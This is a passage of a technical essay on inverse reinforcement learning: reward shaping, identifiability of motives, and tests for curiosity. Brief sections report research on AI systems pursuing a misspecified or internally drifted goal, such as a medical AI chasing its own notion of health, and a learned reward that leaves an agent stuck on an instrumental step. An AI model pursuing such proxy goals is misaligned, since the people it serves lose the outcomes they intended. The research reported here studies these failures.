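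If an agent's reward is always zero, every action is equally good, so any behavior is optimal. A reward of zero therefore fits any agent an observer could watch. Ng and Russell called this *degeneracy*: for any policy, there is a large set of reward functions that would make it optimal. They suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes zero, but the preference for a wide margin comes from the researcher, not the agent's behavior. A noisy model excludes zero for a better reason, because a Boltzmann-rational agent with nothing to gain would choose at random, but it still leaves many other possible reward functions.

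### Rewards that produce the same behavior

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which ones. Part of their answer is *potential-based shaping*, which adds to each reward the discounted change in some score of the agent's state:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and Φ is the score, or *potential*. The score can be any function of the state, provided it is zero wherever the process ends.

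For example, a carpenter at home with a stack of timber can sell it at once for 3, or take it to a workshop and sell a finished table for 5 the next day. The carpenter can also sit idle in the workshop. The three states are home, workshop and finished, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the workshop has a potential of 5 and the other states have 0, the rewards change as follows:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
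|---|---|---|
| Sell the timber at home | 3 | 3 |
| Go to the workshop | 0 | 4.5 |
| Sell the table | 5 | 0 |
| Sit idle in the workshop for a day | 0 | −0.5 |

Under the original rewards, the workshop route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the carpenter takes it. Under the shaped rewards, it is also worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 4.5. A day of idling reduces the value by 0.5 in both cases. The two carpenters would therefore behave identically, although one goes to the workshop only for the sale, while the other gets the whole reward on arrival and nothing from the sale.

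The total is the same for any course of action because the agent loses, on leaving a state, whatever score it gained on entering. Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which the agent's actions don't affect.

Skalse and colleagues also describe *redistribution* over next states, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but doesn't change behavior, because it preserves the average reward for each action in each state. Suppose half of all boxes hold a prize. One agent gets a reward of 2 for finding a prize and 0 for finding nothing, while another gets 1 for opening a box, whatever is inside. Opening a box is worth 1 on average to both, so they open the same boxes.

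How much an observer can recover depends on the behavioral model:

- For Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy agents, the policy determines the reward function up to shaping and redistribution. Any reward function that the observer can reach by those two changes fits equally well, and no other does.
- For optimal agents, many more reward functions fit. The observer can assign any long-term value to each state and choose any rewards that make the best actions achieve those values and the other actions fall short, by however much.

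Mistakes are informative because they show how much the agent has at stake. An optimal carpenter goes to the workshop whether the timber sells for 3 or for 4. A noisy carpenter, whose odds of choosing an option rise by a factor of about 2.7 for each extra unit of reward, goes there 82 percent of the time if the timber sells for 3 and 62 percent if it sells for 4. But these percentages are the same under the original and the shaped rewards, so noise doesn't help to tell those apart. The observer must also know how noisy the agent is. As *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out, a change in the scale of the rewards can look the same as a change in noise.

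If rewards depend only on the current state and action, redistribution is impossible and shaping is the only remaining source of ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents this version of the result for noisy agents and credits it partly to economists writing in 2002.

This ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants a machine to copy the carpenter in the same environment, since every reward function that fits leads to the same best policy. Skalse and Abate note that it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the agent is after. It also matters when the environment changes. If 90 percent of boxes held prizes, opening one would be worth 1.8 to the agent that wants prizes and still 1 to the agent that likes opening boxes. A third agent, which gains 100 from a prize and loses 98 from an empty box, would have behaved like the other two before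 the change, but opening a box would now be worth 80.2 to it. Skalse and colleagues prove that such differences have no limit, because wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old, a reward function that fits the old behavior can give the actions any values. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops methods for choosing those environments.

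### From reward functions to motives

The problem of telling terminal from instrumental curiosity fits this framework if we treat what the agent believes as part of its state.

| Inverse reinforcement learning | Inferring why an agent seeks information |
|---|---|
| State | Belief state |
| Action | Getting a signal, or acting on what one knows |
| Transition probabilities | How likely each signal is, and what belief it leads to |
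| Reward function | Motive: a value placed on payoffs, on knowing, or on both |
| Environment | The uses the information might have |

The carpenter's workshop then corresponds to being well informed. An agent might value that state only for the decisions it makes possible, or might get its reward on reaching it. A potential could be a score of how much the agent knows. A reward for learning might then cancel out, just as the reward for reaching the workshop does.

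Some feelings about news also leave no trace in behavior. Suppose a patient's pleasure is 10 times their probability of being healthy, and they are 70 percent sure they are healthy, so their pleasure is 7. A perfect test would raise it to 10 with probability 0.7 and lower it to 0 with probability 0.3, for an average of 7. Any other test gives the same average, because an agent that updates correctly can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. This patient enjoys good news and suffers from bad news, but chooses tests exactly as someone indifferent to both would. An observer could detect such feelings only if they were unequal, as when a patient dreads bad news more than they hope for good.

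Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats the environment as known and only the reward function as unknown. The agent that valued bits for their own sake and the forecaster with a logarithmic score differed in both environment and reward function. An observer of curiosity who doesn't know which decisions an agent expects to face has a harder task in this respect, because they have to infer the agent's environment as well as its motive.

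### When beliefs are unknown too

The parallel is limited because the standard results assume an agent that knows how its environment works. An agent that seeks information is unsure of something, and the observer may not know what it believes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that if the description of the agent's state is incomplete, the inferred reward function can encode the agent's beliefs.

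This can lead an observer to infer terminal curiosity that the agent doesn't have, as with the agent that could give up 5 units to look at an unexplored source. With 300 days left and a 1 percent chance of gaining 1 unit a day, looking is worth only 3 units. An agent that thinks the chance is 2 percent will value looking at 6 units and give up the 5. An observer who assumes the agent knows the correct chance will have to explain why it gave up 2 units more than looking was worth, and may conclude that it values knowledge for its own sake.

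Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, measure how well an observer can predict what an AI system will do in a new environment, under favorable conditions. The system maximizes its expected payoff according to an internal model of the world. In the environment where the observer watches it, the system correctly predicts the effects of each decision, a condition the researchers call *grounding*. The observer also sees the payoffs.

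In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. In the original environment, A works for two patients in five and B for three in five. The system will now treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree about everything in the original environment. In one, B will work for four of the new patients in five and A for only one. In the other, A will work for four in five and B for two. An observer can't tell which model the system has, and so can't tell which treatment it will choose. The data do show that the system must think B's success rate among the new patients is between 40 percentage points below A's and 80 points above it, but that range leaves open which treatment it thinks is better.

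The observer can sometimes predict what the system will do, especially when the new condition was already common in the old environment. If the system learns only that something has changed, and not how, its past behavior doesn't rule out any decision. These are worst-case results, and an observer who knows more about how causes and effects are connected can narrow the range of possible decisions.

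Bellot and colleagues then drop the assumption that the observer sees what the agent values. The medical AI may have come to pursue its own notion of health instead of the measured one. If nothing links the two, the observer can't use its past behavior to narrow down what it will do in a new environment. If measured health implies the system's own notion at least 90 percent of the time, the range becomes −64 to 82 points. An observer trying to identify a motive has the same problem from the start, because they don't yet know what the agent values. If a person has bought only useful signals, the observer can't tell whether they would also buy a useless one.

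### Trading goals against mistakes

So far we have assumed that the agent reasons well from whatever it believes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who doesn't know how well the agent reasons. They split the agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes every bias and mistake. The observer sees only the behavior that the two produce together. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function.

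A woman who always pays for a signal that cannot help her may value knowing and be good at getting what she values. She may want only money and wrongly believe that the signal is useful. Or she may hate knowing and be so bad at planning that she always does the opposite of what she wants. In general, reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the predicted behavior the same.

When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and planner together. They find that preferring simplicity doesn't help here, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the agent wants nothing and acts as it does regardless. In another, the agent is rewarded for doing whatever it does. Describing either takes barely more than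 describing the behavior itself. The reversed explanation is also about as simple as the sensible one.

A sensible account of a human being has to include many details, such as why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that every sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, but they can't prove it, partly because no one has defined "sensible".

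Watching the agent in more environments can remove ambiguities like the one about the boxes, but it need not remove this one, since each explanation can include a planner that covers all the environments. The observer needs an assumption about how the agent reasons or what it is likely to want. People make such assumptions all the time and often agree about one another's motives. Nobody seriously proposes that the woman hates knowledge, but it is reasonable to suggest that she misunderstood the signal. A researcher who rules that out is assuming something about her reasoning that her purchases alone can't support.

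### Agents that are still learning

The results about shaping apply to agents that have settled into a policy. An agent that is still learning can reveal more, because an observer can see how it reacts to what happens.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) describes a choice between two actions, each of which leads to an apple or a banana. If both actions lead to either fruit half the time, an agent that knows this has no reason to prefer one action, and an observer can't tell from its choices which fruit it likes. A beginner who doesn't know the odds might try one action, get an apple and then repeat the action. The beginner is wrong to think that the action affects which fruit comes up, but has shown a liking for apples.

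Rewards that differ only by shaping can also lead to different behavior during learning. Suppose both carpenters start with no idea what anything is worth, and estimate the value of each move as its immediate reward plus their current estimate of what comes next. After trying each route once, the carpenter with the original rewards values going to the workshop at 0, because the trip itself gave no reward and the sale came later. This carpenter will tend to sell timber at home for a while. The carpenter with the shaped rewards already values the trip at 4.5 and will tend to return to the workshop. Once they have learned enough, the two behave the same again.

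Giles and Chan tested this in a simulated environment with four states and three actions. They shaped one reward function in three ways, so that a settled agent would act the same under the original and all three variants. Observing a settled agent gave no information about which reward function it had. When the agent was still learning and not too noisy, the observer became almost certain of the right one within 500 trials. This is perhaps the most hopeful result for telling means from ends by behavior, since the usual method could not distinguish the four reward functions.

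Inferring rewards from a learner's behavior depends on knowing that the agent is learning. In another simulation, a small grid with 25 possible reward functions, an observer who mistook a learner for a settled agent did barely better than the 4 percent expected from guessing. Getting the details of the learning rule slightly wrong did less damage. In the same grid, settled agents that made few mistakes revealed more about their rewards than learners did.

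Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, studied agents choosing among slot machine levers. The time an agent takes to give up on a lever while exploring indicates how much worse that lever is than the best one, whereas an agent that has already found the best lever shows only that the others are worse. An observer who knows the agent's exploration method and what the best lever pays on average can estimate the average payout of every other lever from a single agent's actions, without seeing any payouts. To halve the smallest error that any method can guarantee for a lever, the agent must pull it about four times as often. An observer can't estimate the payouts from an agent that tries levers at random for a fixed period and then commits to the best, because its exploration would look the same whatever the levers paid.

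Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, extend this warning to all agents whose average loss from not knowing the best action shrinks to zero over time. An observer who knows only this about how the agent learns can be sure of recovering at most which action is best. If the observer also knows that the agent is approaching Boltzmann-rational behavior at a certain rate, and how noisy that behavior is, the observer can recover the relative sizes of the rewards too. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, likewise assume a particular learning rule and a known learning rate.

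All of these methods treat exploration as a side effect of learning to get reward, which is a problem when the question is whether an agent is curious. For the agents that Guo and colleagues studied, the number of times an agent pulls a lever is roughly proportional to the inverse square of how much worse that lever is than the best one. If an agent liked trying things and so pulled a bad lever four times as often as it needed to, the observer would conclude that the gap between that lever and the best one was half its true size.

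### Mistaking a means for an end

A wrong inference about motive can harm someone who acts on it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she eats vegetables only for her health.

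Marklund and colleagues then show how much harm a small error of this kind can do. An agent moves among three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, and the agent rarely succeeds in leaving it, say once in 100 tries. When it does, it reaches an instrumental state, which gives a reward of −1. From there it can go on to the goal, which gives a large reward, say 100, and sends it back to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving, which earns about 0.97 per step. Suppose an observer credits the instrumental state itself with a reward of only 5. A machine that maximizes this mistaken reward function will stay there, because staying appears to earn 5 per step and moving on only about 1.03. Staying actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. They prove that even the slightest blending of a state's reward with its long-term value has this effect if the goal is valuable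 enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

A carpenter who got 4.5 for every day spent in the workshop would never leave. Shaping avoids this by offsetting the reward with later deductions. The carpenter with the shaped rewards gets 4.5 for reaching the workshop but loses 0.5 for each idle day.

A common method for learning rewards can produce this error. People compare short clips of behavior, and the method assumes they judge only what happens in each clip. If they also consider where each clip is leading, the learned reward will include the value of what comes later. Marklund and colleagues prove that, when the clips show single steps, the method can learn each state's long-term value and treat it as the state's reward. They point to a 2018 experiment in which a program learned to play *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback. To finish the level, the program had to climb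 a ladder on the way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

According to Marklund and colleagues, the danger is greatest when an agent can reach the goal only rarely but can repeat a burdensome step toward it any number of times. Gathering information can fit that description. A patient who reads about an illness to choose a treatment may make that choice only once, but an assistant that infers the patient enjoys the reading can supply articles indefinitely.

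## When a reward for learning leaves the best behavior unchanged

A reward for learning can leave an agent's best behavior unchanged, just as two carpenters can behave identically even though one gets a reward for reaching the workshop and the other only for selling a table. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) shows when this happens for agents that don't know what kind of world they are in and explore it as well as possible. A plain reward for each bit learned doesn't quite have the form this result requires, but it is close enough to limit how differently a curious agent will behave.

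### Making knowledge part of the agent's state

The ordinary shaping result covers a *Markov decision process*, a problem with fixed states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. An agent that still has something to learn doesn't know all of these probabilities and rewards. It may consider several possible worlds, each with its own transition probabilities and rewards, and assign a probability to each.

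A *Bayes-adaptive* decision process turns this back into a problem with known rules. The agent's state now includes its history of visited states, actions and rewards. From this history, the agent can use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each world is. The reward for an action is its average over those worlds, weighted by their probabilities. Before acting, the agent can also calculate how likely each possible longer history is and what it would believe after each one.

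A policy in this process specifies an action for every possible history, so it is a complete method of learning and acting. The best policy takes into account what the agent will learn and how that will change its later choices. Histories can be very long, but a belief state can replace them, as *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) notes for a related class of problems.

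Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where it can eat 21 units of food per step. A nearby bush provides 150 units per step with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Moving between the plants takes one step and uses up 5 units. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420.

A caterpillar that compared only fixed plans would value moving to the bush for good at 280, because the bush is probably empty, and would never leave the weed. But a caterpillar that allows for its own learning knows that it would come back if it found nothing. It values trying the bush at

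$$-5+0.95\left[0.1\cdot\frac{150}{0.05}+0.9\left(0-0.95\cdot 5+0.95^2\cdot\frac{21}{0.05}\right)\right]\approx 600$$

so it goes to look.

Lidayan and colleagues split the value of any situation into two parts. If V(s, h) is the value of being in physical state s with history h, and h₀ is the history at the start, then

$$V(s,h)=\underbrace{V(s,h)-V(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}}+\underbrace{V(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}$$

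The *value of opportunity* is what the agent's physical position would be worth if it had learned nothing. Here, *value of information* means the difference made by what the agent has already learned, so it can be negative when the news is bad.

With its original beliefs, the caterpillar's position on the weed is worth 600. If it knew the bush held food, the position would be worth 2,845, so the value of information would be 2,245. If it knew the bush was empty, the position would be worth 420, so the value of information would be −180. The value of information in the usual sense is the average over the two answers, 0.1 × 2,245 − 0.9 × 180, or about 62.

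The value of information is zero when nothing the agent has learned helps it get more reward. Lidayan and colleagues therefore think a reward for information gain guides exploration well only where all information about the world is useful.

### Which rewards never change the best policy

Let φ be any score of the agent's history, such as how much it knows, and let d be the discount factor. A potential-based reward on the history has the form

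$$F(h_t)=d\,\varphi(h_t)-\varphi(h_{t-1})$$

Lidayan and colleagues prove that an added reward preserves optimal exploration in every Bayes-adaptive problem if and only if it has this form. To show that rewards of this form preserve optimal exploration, they use the same cancellation as in the carpenter's case, which leaves only −φ(h₀).

The proof that no other form of added reward is safe uses a counterexample, following the method of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the 1999 paper that introduced potential-based shaping. Suppose that, at some step, an added reward exceeds what the required form allows by Δ. In the counterexample, the action leading to that step earns Δ/2 less than an alternative, and no ordinary rewards come afterward. The alternative is therefore better by Δ/2, but the added reward makes it worse by Δ/2, so the agent makes the wrong choice.

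The guarantee covers all possible worlds. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against overinterpreting the corresponding part of the ordinary shaping theorem. A reward of some other form may be harmless in a particular world, but no one can guarantee that it will be harmless in all of them.

Bahrpeyma also states that the score must be bounded if the process never ends, a condition that matters especially when the score depends on history. Otherwise, any added reward could fit the formula, because the score could be a running total of past rewards, scaled up at each step to offset the discounting. The cancellation would then leave the whole total at the end, where the agent's choices do affect it. Uncertainty about a finite number of possibilities is bounded, because uncertainty among N possibilities never exceeds log₂ N bits.

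*Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022) finds much the same freedom in the search for the source of a smell. It compares the choice of potential to gauge invariance in physics, where different mathematical descriptions correspond to the same observable facts.

### A reward for information as a charge on uncertainty

Lidayan and colleagues note that information gain is potential-based when the discount factor is 1. If H is the agent's current entropy and H′ is its entropy after the next step, the gain is H − H′. This has the required form with φ equal to −H, so φ measures how certain the agent is.

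Their paper doesn't work out what happens to this reward at other discount factors. The following derivation is ours, and the first step is simple algebra:

$$H-H'=(H-dH')-(1-d)H'$$

The first part, H − dH′, is potential-based, so it doesn't affect the best policy, and all of the effect on behavior comes from the second part. An agent that gets a reward for every bit it learns therefore acts like one that gets no such reward but receives a small penalty at every step for each bit it still doesn't know. At d = 0.99, the penalty is 0.01 per bit per step, or 0.01λ if the agent values each bit at λ instead of 1.

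For example, if an agent can look at a hidden fair coin at any time and values a bit of information at 1, looking at once gives it a reward of 1. Looking ten steps later gives it 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The discounted penalties for ten steps of uncertainty equal the difference of about 0.10. If it never looks, the penalties add up to 1 and cancel the whole reward.

Under a plain reward for information, an agent that discounts later rewards prefers to learn at once. The exactly potential-based reward, H − dH′, also gives the agent 0.01 per step for each bit it has yet to learn. This offsets the loss from waiting, so the total is worth the same whenever the agent looks, or even if it never does. A taste for knowledge that did not change optimal behavior would therefore have to include a small pleasure in having something left to find out.

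The running charge also has an instrumental explanation. Suppose the forecaster with the logarithmic score had to make a forecast at every step, for a hundredth of the usual score, and couldn't see the result. It would then behave exactly like the agent that values each bit at 1.

### What remains when the future is finite

At a discount factor of 1 the charge disappears, but this doesn't make curiosity invisible if the agent's future has an end. Over T steps, the rewards for information add up to

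$$\lambda(H_0-H_T)$$

The agent can't change its initial uncertainty, H₀, but it can change its final uncertainty, H_T. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for potentials in general. The final potential stays in the total reward, and the agent can influence it through the state it finishes in.

An agent that values each bit of information at 1 unit of reward will give up 0.5 units to see the result of a coin flip, even if the result is useless and the agent is on its last step, while a purely instrumental agent won't. Their optimal policies therefore differ, although the reward for information has the potential-based form at every step.

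The difference is limited, however, because the total reward for information can't exceed λH₀, no matter how long the agent lives. The limit is often lower. If the best policy for getting ordinary rewards would leave U bits unresolved on average, any other policy could give a curious agent at most λU more reward for learning. The agent will therefore never give up more than λU in ordinary reward to learn more. If the best policy would resolve everything anyway, the agent gives up nothing.

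The agent that valued each bit at 25 units and had 300 days left gave up 5 units to look at the unexplored source, although looking added only 3 to its expected earnings. Its curiosity reduced its expected earnings by 2 units, compared with the 300 it would get from the known source. Because there were only about 0.08 bits to learn, it would never have accepted a much larger loss.

When the total reward for information has a fixed limit, it matters less as the horizon gets longer, because ordinary rewards can keep growing. For agents that compare policies by average reward per step over an endless future, as in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019), the reward for information averages out to zero. These agents are also indifferent to any one-time loss of reward, so we can't tell from the average whether they would accept such a loss for a single observation.

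The argument also assumes that the amount to learn is finite. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the undiscounted total of information gain converges if the agent's initial beliefs have finite entropy. But that total can still be very large. A world with a million independent hidden coins has a million bits to learn, so an agent with an ordinary lifespan might always have a reason to keep looking.

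Forbes and colleagues describe setting the final potential to zero as a standard way to remove what is left over at the end. When the potential is minus the agent's entropy, zero means complete certainty, so this is equivalent to telling the agent all the answers at the end. The agent then collects λH₀ whatever it does. If an experimenter could credibly promise to reveal the answers at the end, an agent that wanted only to know and did not discount future rewards would have no reason to give up anything to find out sooner.

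Lidayan and colleagues object to a related method that subtracts all the agent's extra rewards at the end of each episode (one complete attempt at a task). What an agent learns in one episode may still be useful in the next, so a score for information shouldn't fall to zero when an episode ends. They prove that if the score is bounded and never falls, the policy that maximizes ordinary and extra rewards together eventually becomes nearly optimal for the ordinary rewards alone, because the increases in such a score eventually become too small to matter.

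### Rewards for surprise

Some rewards that researchers call curiosity don't have this limit. One common kind rewards an agent for surprise, which is greater for observations the agent thought less probable. If the agent gave an observation probability p, the surprise is −log₂ p bits.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a demonstration of idealized learning agents, separates the unpredictability of what an agent will see into uncertainty in its beliefs and noise in the environment. In Pruss's example, a coin is equally likely to be fair or double-headed, so its next toss carries 0.81 bits of surprise on average. Of that, 0.31 bits is information about which coin the agent has. The other 0.5 bits is noise, since half the time the coin is fair and its tosses are unpredictable even to someone who knows the coin is fair.

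If the agent keeps watching, its rewards for information fade, because there was only one bit to learn about which coin it had. Its rewards for surprise don't fade if the coin is fair, since every toss brings another full bit of surprise. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that rewards for information gain approach zero as the agent becomes certain how its environment works. Rewards based on prediction errors can persist wherever the environment is noisy.

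Whether an agent values surprise or information makes a large difference to its behavior. Suppose an agent values each bit of surprise at 1 and has a job that pays 0.9 per step. It will give up the job to watch a fair coin being flipped and lose 0.9 for every step it stays, which comes to 900 over 1,000 steps and 9,000 over 10,000. An agent that values only information about which coin it has would give up at most 1 unit in total. A long enough record of ordinary choices could therefore reveal a taste for surprise, even if it could not reveal a taste for information.

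In a world with no noise, a taste for surprise is much harder to tell apart from a taste for information gain. All surprise then comes from ignorance, so the expected surprise of an observation equals its expected information gain. If an agent knows that a coin is either double-headed or double-tailed, it gets one bit of surprise and one bit of information from the first toss, and none of either from later tosses.

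Human curiosity may include both kinds. Somebody who wonders how magnetism works has a question that can be answered for good, while a fan who wants to know the football results has a new question every week. If each result gives the fan pleasure and each new fixture takes none away, the total pleasure has no fixed limit. The formula H − H′ would subtract reward when a new match was scheduled and the fan became uncertain again, but it isn't obvious that people feel such a loss. The limit of λH₀ applies only to a taste for reducing a fixed stock of uncertainty, or to one in which new uncertainty counts as a loss.

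### Near-ties, timing and imperfect planning

When the limit does apply, curiosity changes an optimal agent's choices only where the ordinary rewards are close. At a discount factor of 0.95, trying the bush is worth 180 more to the caterpillar than staying on the weed, so it explores whether or not it is curious. The advantage shrinks as the discount factor falls. An incurious caterpillar explores only if its discount factor is above about 0.8154, while one that values each bit at 1 explores if it is above about 0.8142. An observer would see a difference only at discount factors between these two. At a discount factor of 0.8, a caterpillar would explore only if it valued each bit at about 12 or more.

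When an agent looks for information can reveal more than whether it looks. Suppose an agent must guess, 100 steps from now, how a coin landed, and can look at the coin without penalty at any step before guessing. An instrumental agent with no other use for the answer has no reason to look early. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that also values learning the answer for its own sake, at 1 unit of reward, would give up as much as 0.63 units to look on the first step instead of the hundredth. Both agents will have looked by the time they guess, so an observer who recorded only whether they looked would miss the difference.

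These comparisons assume agents that plan perfectly. A potential-based reward can still affect what an agent tries while it is learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization* proves that, for a program that learns a table of action values, such a reward has the same effect as starting with different estimates. If the potential measures knowledge, the program in effect starts with higher estimates for actions in states where it is well informed.

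An agent that can't plan far ahead may also respond to a reward that wouldn't change a perfect planner's behavior. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, Eck, Soh and colleagues simulated a robot that could earn 10 by collecting a good rock, lose 10 by collecting a bad one, or earn a guaranteed 10 by leaving. When it planned only a few steps ahead, it tended to leave too early. Adding a potential-based reward for becoming certain about the rocks before leaving made it stay longer and earn more.

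*Information Particle Filter Tree* (Fischer and Taş, 2020) compared the plain reward, H − H′, with the potential-based one, H − dH′, in planning programs with a discount factor d of 0.95. The programs had at most one second to choose each action, and their average scores were mostly similar under the two rewards. The largest difference was in a task where a program had to find its position in a dark corridor and then stop at a target. The program scored 34.8 with the plain reward and 27.8 with the potential-based one, although only the potential-based reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy over an endless future.

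## Choices that could separate the two motives

When most of what an agent learns is useful anyway, a taste for learning has little effect on its best behavior. To find out whether the agent has such a taste, an observer can offer to sell it information that can't affect any payoff it can still influence. A purely instrumental agent will refuse under three conditions:

- The signal is irrelevant to everything the agent can still influence.
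- The agent believes this.
- The price matters to the agent.

### Why an instrumental agent refuses

To prove this, we can split the agent's remaining payoff into two parts, f(x) + g(a, y). The first part depends on facts x that the agent can no longer affect, such as the result of yesterday's lottery. The second part depends on the agent's plan a for all its future actions, and on the facts y that affect how well each plan turns out. These facts y include any evidence the agent will come across later.

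The signal, s, may carry a lot of information about x but carries none about y. Each plan's expected g is then the same after every signal, so the plan that was best before is still best. The expected value of f may rise or fall with the signal, but it averages out to what it was. The signal is therefore worth

$$V=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[f(x)+g(a,y)\mid s]\Big]-\max_a\mathbb{E}[f(x)+g(a,y)]=0$$

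If losing the price c makes the agent worse off, it does better by refusing.

The proof uses the agent's own probabilities, so it depends mostly on the second condition. The first condition matters because an observer can't see what the agent believes, and making a signal useless is the surest way to convince the agent that it is. If the price is zero or doesn't matter to the agent, the agent has no reason to accept or refuse.

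*Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress* describes a common way to meet the first condition with people. Participants can find out at once how much they have won in a predetermined lottery, but they can't change the odds. The information may still be useful. The proof adds f and g, which assumes that winning doesn't change which plan is best, but someone who learns on Monday that a large prize will arrive on Friday might spend the week differently. Small prizes and short delays make this less likely.

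If an agent buys the signal, it doubts that the signal is useless, doesn't mind the price, or wants something besides the payoffs. An observer has to rule out the first two explanations before concluding anything about the third.

### What a price shows

Suppose an agent is offered a useless signal that carries k bits at a price of c. If it buys the signal and no other motive is at work, the value it places on each bit, λ, is at least c/k. If it refuses, λ is below c/k. For example, an agent that pays 0.50 to see how a fair coin landed has a λ of at least 0.50. If it refuses to pay 1.00 for the same kind of signal, λ is between 0.50 and 1.00, and an offer at 0.75 will cut that range in half. A single purchase shows that λ is above zero, but refusals can't show that it is exactly zero, because the agent might have accepted a price lower than any the observer tried.

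*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) uses the same halving method to measure the rewards an agent brings to every task. The agent chooses between staying in a state and leaving for a reference state worth 0, with a known reward or penalty added for staying. If the agent stays when the penalty is 0.3 and leaves when it is 0.4, being in that state is worth between 0.3 and 0.4 to it. Each further task halves that range.

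A useful signal can also give a lower bound on λ if the observer knows its practical value, V. Buying it at price c implies that λ is at least (c − V)/k. The first peek through the clouded window improved the agent's guess by 0.25 on average and provided about 0.19 bits, so an agent that paid 0.30 for it would have to value each bit at 0.26 or more. If the observer knows only that V can't exceed some amount, using that amount for V still gives a valid lower bound.

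All these bounds assume that the agent knows how much reward it gives up for information. *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning* (Embrey, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people know this when they have to learn it from experience. On each trial, participants chose either to find out at once whether they had won or to wait 20 seconds for the result. They won half the time either way, but finding out at once brought an average of 40 points and waiting brought 60. A person who knew this and still chose to find out at once would be giving up an average of 20 points, or 2 cents, for one bit of information.

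People might enjoy early news so much that they overestimate the points that come with it, and so give up money without realizing it. In their first experiment, Embrey and colleagues found no sign of such overestimation when they compared people's estimates with those of a control group that got no early news. In the second, people who got early news sometimes gave less accurate estimates during the task, but their estimates didn't consistently favor the informative option.

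### Changing what the information is for

An observer can vary how useful the information is, rather than removing every use of it, and see whether the agent will give up more or less to get it. The table compares an agent that wants only ordinary payoffs with one that wants only bits of information.

| Offer | Wants only payoffs | Wants only bits | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal after the last decision | Refuses | Pays up to λ per bit | The agent expects further decisions |
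| The same signal with a longer horizon | Pays more | Pays the same | The agent enjoys each day of knowing |
| The same signal with higher stakes | Pays more | Pays the same | Higher stakes make the agent more curious |
| A signal that a trusted delegate will use anyway | Refuses | Pays up to λ per bit | The agent wants to check the delegate's work |
| A signal that the agent will forget before it can act | Refuses | Pays if it values finding out, refuses if it values knowing | The agent keeps a note |
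| A signal that can't change the best action | Refuses | Pays up to λ per bit | The agent expects more evidence later |

The horizon test limits the observer's freedom to choose convenient numbers. For an agent with T days left, looking at the unexplored source was worth 0.01T units, because the agent saw a 1 percent chance of gaining 1 unit a day. If the agent also values each bit of information at 25 units, the look is worth about 2 units more, whatever the horizon. The agent will then give up at most about 3 units to look with 100 days left, 4 with 200 and 5 with 300. An observer who plots these amounts against the days left and extends the line back to zero days gets 2, the part due to curiosity. The observer doesn't need to know the agent's estimates of the chance of success or the size of the gain, since the slope of the line gives their product.

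Offering an agent information after its last decision measures its taste for information directly, because the information can no longer help it decide anything. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* describes an extreme case, a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might use up a whole galaxy trying different kinds, until any further improvement was likely to be negligible, and then make only the best one forever. A mind that also liked discovering recipes would keep trying new ones.

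The horizon test fails if the agent keeps enjoying a piece of knowledge for as long as it has it. A person who gets a little satisfaction every day from understanding how magnets work gains more by learning it at 20 than at 80. The price this person will pay rises with the horizon, just as an instrumental agent's does, and may be zero when the horizon is zero.

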